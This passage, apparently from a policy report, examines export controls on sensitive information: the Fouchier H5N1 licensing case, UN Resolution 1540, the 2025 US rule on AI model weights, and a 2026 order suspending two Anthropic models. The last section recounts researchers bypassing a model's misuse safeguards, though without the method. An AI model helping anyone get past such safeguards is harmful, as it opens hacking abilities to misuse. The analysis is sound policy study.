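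Scudellari reported in *H5N1 Researcher to Defy Dutch Gov't?* that Fouchier at first said he would publish without a license. He could have faced up to six years in prison and a fine of about $102,000. He eventually applied under protest. Officials discussed the research with foreign scientists and security experts at a closed meeting in The Hague. Four days later, on April 27, Henk Bleker, the junior minister responsible for trade, granted the license. *Science* published the paper in June.

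The license probably did little to keep the information in the Netherlands. Fouchier had submitted the original manuscript to *Science* in 2011, and the American board had studied it before the Dutch government gave permission for the revised version. The process still let officials examine the risks before the paper was published.

### Two court rulings

The Erasmus Medical Center asked the government to withdraw the license requirement and sued when the government refused. Its lawyers relied on the exemptions for basic research and public information. They argued that Fouchier had wanted to understand how H5N1 could spread between mammals, and that other scientists already knew the methods he had used.

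On September 20, 2013, the District Court of North Holland ruled for the government. The judges held that making the virus airborne was "a practical goal", so the work went beyond basic research. They also held that exceptions to the regulation should be read narrowly, because broad exceptions would undermine it. Scientists could not decide whether their own work was exempt. The judges also referred to Security Council Resolution 1540, which requires states to control weapons-related exports.

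The Amsterdam appeal court set this judgment aside on procedural grounds on July 15, 2015. It held that the medical center no longer had a case to bring, because the center had applied for a license and received it. By this reasoning, the lower court should not have ruled on the arguments. The appeal judges did not decide whether Fouchier's work counted as basic research or whether the government had been entitled to demand a license.

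The appeal decision set aside the ruling in the government's favor but did not replace it with one against the government. Ministers later told the Tweede Kamer that the decision left the export control system intact, and that a license requirement was not a ban on publication because officials weighed each application.

Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch political scientist who had worked on the biosecurity code, told Arms Control Law that a researcher who wanted a ruling would have to go to court before applying for a license or after being refused one. Either route could delay a paper for years. Publishing without a license could also lead to a ruling, but the researcher would risk prosecution. Most researchers will therefore apply for licenses, and if the government usually grants them, the legal question may stay open indefinitely.

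### Basic research with a practical goal

The 2013 judgment had a reasonable basis in the text of the exemption. Fouchier's team set out to learn whether the virus could become airborne, and producing such a virus was a specific aim. But nearly every experiment has a specific aim. A physicist who builds a detector to find a new particle has one, and few people would deny that her research is basic. It would be better to read the exemption as depending on what the scientists hoped to do with the result.

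That reading would not necessarily have helped Fouchier. Van der Bruggen pointed out that Fouchier called his work fundamental when arguing against the license, but said on other occasions that it was meant to help prevent or treat bird flu. Virologists who do dangerous experiments have good reason to emphasize such benefits, because funders and the public want to know why the risk is worth taking. But the more convincingly they argue that the work will lead to vaccines or better monitoring, the weaker their claim to the exemption becomes.

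The claim that the methods were already public resembles *The Progressive*'s defense of its hydrogen bomb article. Other scientists may have known every technique Fouchier used without knowing that this combination would work. That new result both made the paper worth publishing and worried the security officials. The public-domain exemption could cover the known techniques, but it is hard to see how it could cover unpublished findings about the virus.

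The virologists had a stronger argument about the ruling's consequences. Fouchier told CIDRAP News that if the court was right, hundreds of papers a year across the EU on listed pathogens would need permits. He thought the list made little sense as a guide to biological weapons. It omitted H7N9, another bird flu virus, which had infected 135 people in China earlier in 2013 and killed 43 of them. Fouchier and other scientists were planning experiments on H7N9, some of which might make it more transmissible, and he concluded that the ruling would not cover those experiments. So a scientist might have needed a permit for a fairly harmless paper on a listed virus but not for a more alarming one on a virus not yet listed.

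The Australia Group's catch-all rule, which lets governments control unlisted items, only partly closes this gap. It applies when the authorities suspect that an item may contribute to a weapons program, and the recipient here was the journal *Science*, which was not under suspicion. The security argument was that an unknown reader might misuse the paper. That is a reason to consider the danger of the information itself, but export licensing officers are more used to judging buyers.

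A license also does nothing to prevent laboratory accidents. If the Dutch government had refused Fouchier's license, the virus would still have been in his laboratory. By 2015, according to Arms Control Law, the wider debate had moved from terrorism toward the safety of making such viruses at all.

### When a paper becomes an export

The export rules already covered technical data sent abroad electronically, which easily includes an unpublished manuscript emailed from Rotterdam to a journal in Washington. Andrew Pekosz, a virologist at Johns Hopkins University, was therefore wrong about the law when he told CIDRAP News that export licenses were meant for tangible things, though he was right that applying them to a manuscript was a big departure from usual practice.

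Once a journal has made a paper freely available, it is in the public domain and anyone can send it abroad, but the author may still need an export license for the steps leading to publication. A Dutch scientist who submitted a paper to a Dutch journal would formally export nothing, even though foreigners could read it online within minutes of publication. Van der Bruggen told Arms Control Law that a license might be needed in that case too, but that neither court had dealt with the question.

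The same difficulty applies to talks and private conversations. Fouchier had announced his first results in Malta before anyone asked him for a license. He stopped discussing the disputed details during the dispute, but no licensing office could realistically approve every conference answer or email in advance. A journal submission is much easier to control because the scientist has written everything down, chosen a recipient and usually given his name and employer. The rule therefore falls most heavily on scientists who want to publish openly.

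U.S. Commerce Department controls normally exclude unclassified research that scientists intend to publish, such as Fouchier's paper. Requiring a license would also have faced the constitutional objections to prior restraint that encryption researchers raised. The American board could therefore only ask for cuts. The Dutch government could require a license but had no agreed way to judge which results were too dangerous.

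After the dispute, the Dutch government asked the Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) who should assess such research, and how. According to Van der Bruggen, the academy's response, *Improving biosecurity* (2013), recommended a permanent commission that scientists could consult from the funding stage onward, and again if a project produced something unexpected. This would have been more useful than a license at the end, since a funder can still change an experiment before anyone has done it. But it could not have removed the problem entirely, because Fouchier's own results surprised him.

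The government rejected the commission in October 2014, saying that its export control and biosecurity offices had enough expertise. The academy objected that both offices belonged to the government and that the misuse of research was a broader issue than exports. Erasmus Magazine's *No advisory committee for ‘dangerous’ research* quotes the academy's reaction: "There’s the same uncertainty as before."

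## Security Council Resolution 1540: a duty on every state

The Dutch judges who ruled against Ron Fouchier in 2013 referred to Resolution 1540, although the Netherlands already controlled exports through the EU and the Australia Group. The resolution made much more difference, at least on paper, to the many countries that belonged to no supplier group and had few or no export controls.

President George W. Bush asked the Security Council for such a resolution in September 2003. Over the next few months, the exposure of A. Q. Khan's smuggling network showed that the existing treaties, which mainly bind governments, were not enough. Many of Khan's suppliers were private companies and middlemen, and some worked in countries where making centrifuge parts for a foreign customer broke no law. Datan (2005), in *Security Council Resolution 1540*, writes that the American idea began mainly as a counter-proliferation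 initiative and became a narrower code of conduct that the five permanent members could accept. The final text, which the Council adopted unanimously on April 28, 2004, does not authorize the use of force.

### What the resolution requires

In Resolution 1540, the UN Security Council imposed three duties on every state. States may not support non-state actors that try to develop, acquire or use nuclear, chemical or biological weapons or the missiles to deliver them. They must pass and enforce laws that prohibit non-state actors from making, possessing or transferring such weapons, and from helping or financing anyone who tries. They must also set up domestic controls to stop the weapons from spreading, including controls over "related materials". A non-state actor is any person or organization acting without a state's lawful authority, so the term covers an engineering firm or a professor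 as well as a terrorist group.

The resolution applies to information through its definition of related materials. These are "materials, equipment and technology" that international treaties and arrangements or national control lists cover, and that someone could use to design, develop, produce or use the weapons. The third duty includes "appropriate effective" export controls over such items, with criminal or civil penalties for violations. Together, these provisions oblige every UN member to control exports of weapons technology.

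The resolution does not mention email, downloads or training, but it requires export controls to be effective. Engineers send most of their designs electronically, so a control that covered paper drawings but not email could hardly count as effective. Later resolutions support this reading. Since 2008, resolutions renewing the mandate of the committee that monitors Resolution 1540 have referred in their preambles to the need to control intangible transfers and access to information useful for nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Preambles impose no duties, but they are good evidence of what the Council thinks the original duty covers.

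The definition also gives some legal weight to the supplier groups' lists. Many other states copy the Australia Group's voluntary lists, and the resolution's reference to "arrangements" presumably includes them. A country that has never joined a supplier group may therefore have a binding duty to control items that the group's members chose. The lists' exemptions for published information and basic research presumably apply too, so nothing in the resolution clearly requires a state to restrict textbooks or journals.

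The resolution is less clear about how much technology a state must control. UNICRI's *All About Operative Paragraph 3 (c) and (d)* (2024), an explainer from the UN's crime and justice research institute, points out that the text does not specify which materials, equipment or technologies the controls should cover. The resolution only "calls upon" states to develop control lists "when necessary", which is weaker than the "decides" that introduces the binding duties. So a state must control exports but is only encouraged to list the items that need a license. However, putting an item on a national list is enough to bring it within the resolution's definition of "related materials". If a government listed an AI model because it could help someone design a biological weapon, the model would arguably become a related material, at least for that government.

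UNICRI describes the export and border controls as a way to keep items from non-state actors. The paragraph that requires these controls is broader, because it refers to preventing the spread of the weapons without specifying recipients. On the broader reading, a state also has to control what its companies sell to foreign governments, as most export laws already do.

### Reports, matrices and assistance

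The Council created the 1540 Committee, made up of all Council members, to monitor the resolution. The committee was to last no more than two years, and every state was to send it a first report within six months. The Council has repeatedly renewed the committee's mandate, most recently in November 2022, when it voted unanimously to extend it until November 30, 2032. Security Council Report's *Non-Proliferation* (2022) calls the negotiations over that extension difficult. Russia put forward a rival draft but withdrew it.

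A small group of experts working for the committee summarizes each state's laws in a table called a matrix, using national reports and published legislation. The rows follow the resolution's requirements, and the columns separate legal rules from enforcement measures such as penalties. The template has included separate rows for whether a state's controls cover technology and whether they cover intangible transfers, because a law can cover the first without the second. For example, a customs statute might list missile blueprints but define exporting as sending goods across the border.

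The matrix is a useful index, but the committee itself warns that it is not a tool for measuring compliance. The experts do not inspect licensing offices or companies, and they visit a country only if its government invites them. A mostly empty matrix carries no automatic penalty. The Council could adopt a further resolution against a state that ignored its duties, but any permanent member could veto it.

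States that lack lawyers, equipment or trained officials can ask for help, and the 1540 Committee passes their requests to governments and organizations that might provide it. According to the committee's *What's New?* (2025), it published requests from Madagascar, Benin and Guatemala in 2025, as well as the results of an exercise in which the Philippines and Singapore reviewed each other's export controls. Such reviews may be more useful to a licensing officer than another report to the committee, because the officer can ask someone with the same job how to handle a doubtful application.

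The committee moves slowly. It had no chair in early 2025, and the president of the Security Council signed letters in the chair's absence until Panama's ambassador took over as chair around the beginning of June. In September, more than 21 years after the resolution passed, the committee adopted its first technical reference guide on carrying it out, which states may use voluntarily. The next comprehensive review of the resolution is due in 2027.

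### Reports and laws

By March 2023, 185 of the UN's 193 members had sent a first report, according to a briefing by the chair of the 1540 Committee. The other eight were more than eighteen years late. No state had sent a first report during the period the briefing covered. The chair told the Council the same thing a year later, and counted 33 outreach events in 2023, up from 29 in 2022 (1540 Committee, 2024). The committee's news for all of 2025 includes additional information from Laos but no first report from any state. By 2023, only 38 states had sent the committee a voluntary action plan, which sets out what a government still intends to do.

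A reporting rate of 96 percent is impressive for any international duty, but a country can truthfully report that it has no relevant law. One outside assessment from 2021 and 2022 found that more than half of all countries still lacked comprehensive export control legislation. It also found that controls had improved overall since its earlier editions, and that enforcement was among the areas most in need of improvement. Controls on intangible transfers, such as emailed designs, are presumably even rarer, since a country without a proper export law is unlikely to have a working rule for them.

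The UN's 2016 review had reached a similar conclusion. *Integrated Implementation of Strategic Trade Control Regimes* (2022), a guide from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, quotes the review's finding that "for many states significant efforts remain to be made". The guide itself calls implementation of the resolution and two treaties on conventional arms "uneven at best", both in national law and among the officials who apply it.

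Some of this unevenness is reasonable. A small island country with no chemical or aerospace industry has more urgent work for its few government lawyers than setting up a licensing system for missile parts. That argument is fairly strong for materials, which someone has to make and ship through a port, but weaker for information, because a middleman can store designs on a server or register a company almost anywhere. The people behind the Khan network paid attention to where the law was weak.

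### Malaysia and Kenya

A factory near Kuala Lumpur, Malaysia, made centrifuge parts for the network. In October 2003, Western governments seized a shipment of these parts bound for Libya. The company said it had not known what the parts were for, and the Malaysian police did not accuse it of breaking any law. Urs Tinner, a member of the Swiss family whose files later caused trouble in Bern, had worked at the factory as a consultant. According to the police, he took the drawings with him when he left, which even a good customs service would have had difficulty noticing.

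Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010, six years after the resolution. The Act covers technology as well as goods, and it treats sending controlled technology abroad electronically as an export. Malaysia can add controls quickly because it now has this law and a ministry to administer it. The Chaudfontaine Newsletter (2025) reports that the ministry issued a directive on high-performance AI chips in July 2025 and another on items usable in nuclear weapons or missiles in August. The chip directive probably owed more to American worries about chips reaching China than to Resolution 1540, but Malaysia could use the same Act for both.

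Kenya was still considering comparable legislation sixteen years after Malaysia passed its own. *The Strategic Goods Control Bill, 2026* (2026) would create a system of licenses, offenses and penalties. It would also let inspectors enter premises, in some cases without a warrant, search vehicles, and seize goods. Many of its enforcement provisions, such as those on the cost of storing seized goods and on forfeiting them if nobody is prosecuted, suit cargo much better than email. Its sections on checking exporters' compliance and on voluntary disclosure would probably do more to uncover intangible transfers. In the 3D Systems case, one of the first leads came from a customer who volunteered information.

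Malaysia and Kenya have the same duty under the resolution, and neither breaks it merely by choosing a different kind of law. The OSCE's *Best Practice Guide on UN Security Council Resolution (UNSCR) 1540 Export Controls*, written for the European security organization's members, says that each state chooses its own system and there is no single model. This freedom makes it hard to tell when a state has failed in its duty. Malaysia took six years and Kenya more than twenty, but the resolution sets a deadline only for the first report.

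### The Council as a legislature

Many governments objected in 2004 that the Security Council was making law for the whole world. A state normally takes on a duty like this by joining a treaty, after its diplomats have negotiated the text and its parliament has approved it. Only the Council's fifteen members, five of them permanent, could vote on Resolution 1540. The Council had usually used its binding powers against a particular threat, such as an invasion, but this resolution imposed permanent duties on every state. The Council had done something similar on this scale only once before, when it required all states to act against terrorist financing after the attacks of September 11, 2001.

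*UN Security Council Resolution 1540*, a page by the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will, says the resolution "was not easily adopted". More than a third of the UN's members took part in an open debate six days before the vote. India worried that the Council was acting as a legislature, and Pakistan, then a Council member, argued that such an unrepresentative body should not legislate for others. Critics also disliked being lectured on proliferation by the five permanent members, which all had nuclear weapons and accepted no new duty to give them up.

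Supporters replied that the danger was too urgent for a treaty. Chatham House noted in 2004 that the Council could impose obligations more quickly than the usual treaty-making process. A treaty would also have bound only the countries that joined it, and smugglers could have moved to the others. The resolution says it does not change any country's rights under the existing weapons treaties, and it leaves each parliament to write its own laws. Pakistan voted for it in the end, and nearly every state has since sent in a report.

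The argument from urgency was reasonable in the spring of 2004, when nobody knew how many customers Khan had supplied. It is less convincing as an argument for permanent rules, particularly since many states took years to act on them. For those states a treaty might have been just as quick, though it would probably have left out some of the countries that mattered most. The reporting figures show that governments accept the committee's right to ask questions, but not that they would have accepted detailed rules, which the Council did not try to impose. The Council got a unanimous vote partly by leaving the details to each state, which is also why the resulting laws differ so much.

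### From statute to prosecution

Enforcing a law is harder than passing one, and the duty covers both. To enforce a ban on unlicensed transfers of missile software, a country needs licensing officers who can tell which software is sensitive, investigators who can obtain a company's emails, and prosecutors willing to explain a technical file to a judge. It also needs companies and universities that know the rule exists. The resolution asks states to inform industry and the public of their obligations, but it uses the softer phrase "calls upon".

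Publicly known prosecutions suggest that few countries have managed to enforce controls on information. Héau and Brockmann's missile-related cases were heavily American, although many other countries had similar laws. Some governments may settle such cases quietly or have little to prosecute. But even Italy, which had an established licensing system, revoked Hacking Team's global license only after an intruder had published the company's customer list. A country with a new export law copied from a model text, and only two people to administer it, is unlikely to do better.

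## The 2025 export control on AI model weights

An early American export control on AI software covered very few programs. In January 2020 the Commerce Department began requiring a license to export programs specially designed to train a neural network to find objects in satellite imagery and similar data. The rule applied only to programs that let a user mark examples of an object on screen, standardized their size, color and rotation, trained the network on them, and then found the object in new images. Companies needed a license to export to any country except Canada. The department listed the software in a temporary category, which lets it act before its foreign partners agree to a control, and renewed the listing in 2021. A developer could probably have avoided the control by leaving out one of the four functions.

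Five years later, the department controlled the weights of the most advanced AI models, regardless of what the models could do. It identified these models by the amount of computing used to train them.

### Entry 4E091

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) on January 15, 2025, five days before President Biden left office. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also added entry 4E091 to the Commerce Control List. The entry covered the weights of any unpublished AI model trained with at least 10²⁶ arithmetic operations. This total included the first training run, fine-tuning and other later training, but not data collection.

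The bureau classified weights as technology rather than software, which mattered for foreign staff because the deemed-export rule covers technology but not object code. The 2025 rule also covered models trained abroad on chips subject to American export controls.

Exporting the weights to any country required a license or a license exception. The exception allowed companies headquartered in the United States or 18 other places, including Japan, Germany and Taiwan, to receive weights anywhere except Macau and countries under a US arms embargo, such as China. Companies based elsewhere faced a presumption of denial. Switzerland was not among the 18, so a Swiss company could expect a refusal even though an American company could store the same weights in Zurich.

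The export control added no restrictions on hosted access. It was meant to let foreign customers keep using American models over the internet while the weights stayed in secure places. In June 2026, however, the government restricted access to two of Anthropic's models.

### Why weights, and why count operations

BIS chose weights because they are the hardest part of a model to replace. Developers often publish a model's basic design and supporting code, or others can work them out, but a model without trained weights produces nonsense. Training an advanced model's weights takes thousands of advanced chips and several months. Someone who has the weights can also remove a developer's safeguards more easily than someone using the model over the internet. BIS therefore paired the control on weights with one on chips, so that a hostile government could not obtain an advanced American model or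 easily train its own.

They called computing a "reasonable proxy" for performance. Researchers had found that models of a given design generally improve with more training. Developers set a computing budget before they start, so a company could tell in advance whether its next model would need a license. Training at this scale is also hard to hide. Nvidia's H100, a widely used chip released in 2022, performs roughly 400 trillion useful operations a second in training, so 10²⁶ operations would occupy 30,000 of them for a little over three months.

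The drafters were worried about models helping with weapons and cyberattacks, and a capability test would have measured that danger more directly. But a company can run such a test only after training the model, and the result depends on how hard the testers try. Tests of nuclear knowledge also raise the secrecy problem that Anthropic faced with its classifier. The bureau said it would consider better measures as they became available.

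The proxy's weakness was that a company with good enough training methods could build a dangerous model below the threshold. In explaining the rule, the bureau acknowledged in another context that private advances in training methods let the developers of closed models, whose weights they keep to themselves, get more ability from the same amount of computing. The bureau set the line at 10²⁶ because models trained with less computing were already stored around the world and available from foreign developers. It was also the point at which government experts expected the next generation of models to make weapons and cyberattacks significantly easier.

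### Which models the rule would catch

For a simple network, the rule's technical notes count six operations per weight for each piece of training data, two when the model makes a prediction and four when the training program corrects the model. Developers use the same estimate for language models, counting each token, or fragment of a word, as a piece of data. A hypothetical closed model, Alder, with a trillion weights and 15 trillion tokens of training text, would take about 9 × 10²⁵ operations to train and would not need a license. Birch, with as many weights but twice the text, would take 1.8 × 10²⁶ and need a license. Fir, a larger closed model trained with 4 × 10²⁶ operations, would also need one.

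If more than a tenth of a model's training used unpublished text from one closed model, the developer had to add the operations used to train the closed model and generate the text to the new model's total. Elm, a small model, was trained with only 3 × 10²⁵ operations, but a fifth of that training used unpublished text generated by Birch, so its total would be just over 2.1 × 10²⁶. This provision was sensible, because a developer can pass on much of a large model's ability by training a small one on its answers.

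Suppose another developer trains a model called Cedar with 3 × 10²⁶ operations and posts its weights online. Cedar would be exempt because its weights are public. The rule also exempted any closed model trained with fewer operations than it would take to match the strongest published model using the best published methods. If Cedar were that model and government experts decided that matching it would take 2 × 10²⁶ operations, that figure would replace the original threshold for closed models.

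| Model | Weights | Operations counted | Before Cedar's release | After Cedar's release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alder | Closed | 9 × 10²⁵ | No license | No license |
| Birch | Closed | 1.8 × 10²⁶ | License | No license |
| Elm | Closed | Just over 2.1 × 10²⁶ | License | License |
| Fir | Closed | 4 × 10²⁶ | License | License |
| Cedar | Published | 3 × 10²⁶ | Not yet released | No license |

BIS reasoned correctly that nobody would bother to steal a closed model if a stronger one was free to download. But the exemption compared the computing used to train models rather than their capabilities. If Birch's developer had unusually good private methods, Birch might be more capable than Cedar and still be exempt. On a literal reading, Elm would remain controlled even after the model it learned from became exempt.

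The exemption also let other developers affect what the United States controlled. Cedar's release would free American closed models from the control even if its developer were Chinese. Better training methods could not lower the figure later, so Birch's developer would not have to worry about needing a license again.

Companies could adapt a published model and keep the result private. Without a license, they could add up to a quarter of the figure for matching the best published model, or 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations if that was higher. In this example, they could add up to 5 × 10²⁵ operations to Cedar.

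Exempting published weights produced the same oddity as the older public-domain exemptions. Fir's developer would probably be refused a license to send the weights to one Swiss bank, but could post them publicly without one. The bureau defended the exemption on practical grounds, judging that for now the benefits of published models to small companies and independent safety researchers outweighed the risks. It knew of no published model trained above the threshold at the time. The exemption also avoided most of the prior-restraint problem, since nobody needed permission to publish.

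### Storage, employees and cloud customers

A company that received weights under the exception had to store them in a facility that met security conditions by January 15, 2026. The conditions included yearly outside checks against a demanding federal security standard, server rooms without windows, and either guards on constant patrol or an intrusion alarm with a 15-minute response. The weights had to be on devices that held no other organization's data. The company also had to limit how fast data could leave through any connection to the weights. If a thief could copy all the weights through a connection within six months, the company had to replace that connection with a narrow, carefully reviewed interface.

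Unlike most export licenses, these precautions address theft directly. But they were conditions of the exception, which a developer did not need if it kept its weights in the United States. The exception therefore did not require such a developer to protect its weights, which a thief could still have stolen from its domestic servers.

The bureau was much more relaxed about foreign employees. Permanent staff of companies headquartered in the United States or the 18 other places could work with controlled weights without a deemed export license, whatever their citizenship. A Chinese engineer at a San Francisco laboratory could therefore use Fir's weights, although a maker of infrared cameras might need a license to show her a sensor design. This was a reasonable concession, because American AI companies employ many foreigners and a person can't learn a trillion numbers by looking at them. The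 danger is that an employee of any nationality, including an American, copies the file. To address this risk, the storage conditions required staff vetting and a program to detect insider threats.

In the rule, BIS also warned cloud companies, which rent out computing power. Suppose an American cloud company trains Fir for the Texas subsidiary of a Dubai firm. Giving the weights to the subsidiary in Texas is not an export, but the subsidiary could send them to its parent within hours. BIS listed this situation as a "red flag". The cloud company was supposed to ask whether the customer planned to export the weights, and then apply for a license or tell the customer to get one. If it ignored the red flag, the government might accuse it of aiding an illegal export.

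### Arguments over the rule

The drafters wanted strict licensing because they believed a single leak could be permanent. A terrorist group that obtained an advanced model's weights might keep the model's full abilities indefinitely, and copies could spread anywhere. The drafters accepted that foreign companies would find beneficial uses for AI that American ones would miss, so they favored hosted access and trusted data centers over a ban. They also expected foreign developers to keep catching up, so they controlled only the most advanced models and hoped to gain time to study each generation before its weights spread.

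This was a fairly strong argument for protecting weights, but a weaker one for licensing their export. The bureau thought developers already guarded their best closed models carefully. A company that has spent heavily on training a model has its own reasons not to give the weights away abroad, and a thief will not apply for a license, as the Arrow Tech case showed. The license requirement would have mattered most for lawful deals, such as storing a model with a foreign partner, and the most useful part of the rule was probably the security it required in return.

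The Trump administration's Commerce Department rejected the whole framework. In a press release quoted in GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026), the department called the framework's policies "ill-conceived and counterproductive" and said that dropping them would keep the United States at the forefront of AI. It later told GAO that not enforcing the rule would help the market. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, mentions protests from industry and American partners and allies.

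Most of this opposition was probably about chips. By default, the rule limited most countries to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, although approved data-center companies could get more. The limit affected chipmakers, cloud companies and foreign governments immediately, while only a handful of developers could realistically train a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. The weights control may therefore have been dropped mainly because it was part of an unpopular chip rule.

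4E091 was withdrawn before anyone enforced it, so its history doesn't show whether a control on weights would work. Officials never had to check a developer's count of operations or decide how much computing it would take to match the best published model, and no attempted theft tested the storage conditions.

### From a press release to rescission

Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply. Two or three days before the deadline, the Commerce Department announced that it had told its staff not to enforce the rule and would replace it. The department released two versions of the announcement, describing the rescission as "announced" in one and only "initiated" in the other.

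The rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In November 2025 Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the GAO whether the department should have sent its announcement to Congress, which has a fast procedure for rejecting new rules. On February 26, 2026, while the GAO was considering this, the department sent the White House a final rule for review that rescinded parts of the framework, but withdrew it in March, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

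On May 12, 2026, the GAO found that the planned rescission was not yet final, but that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department had to submit to Congress before it could take effect. The department had argued that it was only telling the public how it would use its discretion. The GAO replied that the announcement had in practice removed every company's duties under the rule, unlike a year's leniency for student-loan borrowers, who had still owed their payments.

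The law firm Pillsbury wrote that companies had to judge the risk for themselves. In principle, a developer that sent controlled weights to a Swiss partner in the summer of 2026 still needed a license. Some older chip controls were also in doubt, because the 2025 rule had moved them into its own text. BIS guidance (2026) confirmed that exporters still needed licenses to send advanced chips to foreign branches of Chinese companies.

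The department formally removed 4E091 on November 19, 2026, 22 months after adopting it. According to Morrison Foerster, the new rule rescinded most of the 2025 framework but kept some of its chip provisions.

The same rule moved control back to hardware. Exporters now need a license to send advanced chips to a data center anywhere in the world if they know it will provide significant computing power to companies based in Macau or countries under a US arms embargo. BIS (2026) said the requirement is meant to stop Chinese and other restricted companies from renting chips in a third country that they may not import. The threshold is 12 million units of processing performance, equal to roughly 760 H100s, and data centers that work together as one system count as one. Data centers already above the threshold have 90 days to get a license or risk losing future exports. Inspectors can count the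 chips in a building, which they can't do with copies of a file. The limit is also low enough to make large training runs impractical, since a customer with 760 H100s would need about ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations, though it could run a finished model on far fewer chips.

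## The June 2026 order restricting access to two Anthropic models

The 2025 rule on model weights did not restrict hosted access. On June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to two of its models without a license, including over the internet. Anthropic switched off both models for everyone that evening. The department withdrew the order 18 days later, before any court had ruled on it.

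### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. They share one underlying model, but Fable 5 has much stronger safeguards against misuse, including hacking, and Anthropic offered it to the public. Only a small group of trusted organizations in Project Glasswing could use Mythos 5 to find and fix flaws in important software. Anthropic had set up the project in April because it thought its Mythos models were too good at hacking to release to the public.

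The company and the government already distrusted each other. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) recounts that the Trump administration had told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models after the company refused to let the military use them for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Glasswing improved relations for a while. Then the government approved 111 organizations for access to Mythos, and later learned that Anthropic had added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of ties to China. According to the *Washington Post*, the National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out.

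On June 11 Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told White House officials and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. Jassy said he was also worried about other companies' models. The next day officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick arrived at 5:21 p.m., and both models were offline by 10 p.m.

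Lutnick had sent an is-informed letter, a private notice to one company that a named export now needs a license. The department did not publish it, but reporters saw copies. According to Cyber Security News' *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic’s Claude Mythos 5*, Anthropic needed a license to send either model out of the United States, to move it between or within foreign countries, or to release it to a foreigner in the United States, including an Anthropic employee. The requirement would last until the department sent another letter. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" for any violation.

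Americans could in principle have kept using both models, but Anthropic explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, because the deemed-export rule also covers foreigners inside the United States. A company hiring one engineer can ask to see her passport, but Anthropic would have had to check hundreds of millions of users within a few hours.

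The episode shows that a government can cut off hosted access very quickly. Customers had no copy of the weights, so the shutdown affected all of them at once. But the shutdown was this fast because Anthropic obeyed an order it disagreed with. The company was preparing to sell shares to the public and had a great deal to lose from a criminal case. A foreign developer would have had less reason to comply.

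### How dangerous was the bypass?

Lutnick's letter cited a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might use the models, according to a Reuters report published by Dawn, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter gave no specific details of the government's concern. Both accounts can be true, since the letter could name a general danger without giving evidence for it.

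Anthropic said the bypass had revealed only a few minor software flaws that were already known. When it later tested other models, several less capable ones found the same flaws, including Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese company. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could do the same. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts supported its position in an open letter.

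Administration officials maintained that the bypass unlocked dangerous abilities, and they blamed Anthropic for its response. In Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, a senior official said the company had not taken the request to fix the problem seriously enough. The official said Anthropic had claimed that its chief executive, Dario Amodei, was unreachable at a wellness retreat. A source close to the company denied that there was a retreat and said executives were in touch with the White House within 15 minutes. The source also said that in its first call, the government gave no details and only asked the company to take Fable 5 down. Nearly everyone who described these calls was anonymous and had a side to defend, so it is hard to know who behaved worse.

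The government had a better argument than the flaws in Amazon's report. Only the safeguards kept Fable 5's users from the abilities of Mythos 5, which Anthropic itself thought too dangerous to release widely. A minor bypass might have been the first sign of a serious one, and officials could not determine whether it was in an afternoon. *AISN #75*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that studies AI risks, similarly argued that if people could easily get around the safeguards, Fable might pose foreseeable risks large enough to justify government intervention.

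That is a good reason for a government to act fast, but it does not explain why officials withheld the details from the only company that could fix the problem. A person close to Anthropic also told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. And if any bypass justified an order, no developer could release a model without risking one, because many security experts think people can get around the safeguards on all current models.

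### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied first on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorizes interim controls on emerging and foundational technologies that are essential to national security. The section's examples of interim controls include informing a person that an export needs a license, so sending a private letter was not in itself a misuse of this power. But an export control expert told Reuters that the department had never used the power before.

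It is less clear that a model counts as "technology", which has to be information that people need to develop, produce or use some other item. The law firm Mayer Brown points out in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that Lutnick did not identify any such item for Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Entry 4E091 treated model weights as technology, but the department had promised not to enforce it.

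The second ground was section 744.22(b) of the Export Administration Regulations. It lets the department require a license for a specific export if there is an unacceptable risk that the item will end up in "military-intelligence" use in certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the department some factual basis for this concern. But the firm knows of no precedent for using the rule to require a license for every foreigner, regardless of country or purpose.

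The department could reply that a rule limited to a few countries would be easy to evade, because a Chinese intelligence officer might use an account in Canada or Germany rather than register under his own name from Beijing. This is a reasonable point, but he could just as easily pay an American to open the account, and the order allowed Americans to use the models freely.

The department has often sent is-informed letters to companies that sell chips or chipmaking equipment to China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that these letters usually concern particular buyers and often precede a public rule. Anthropic also received an is-informed letter, but its scope was far broader than usual.

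### Is using a hosted model an export?

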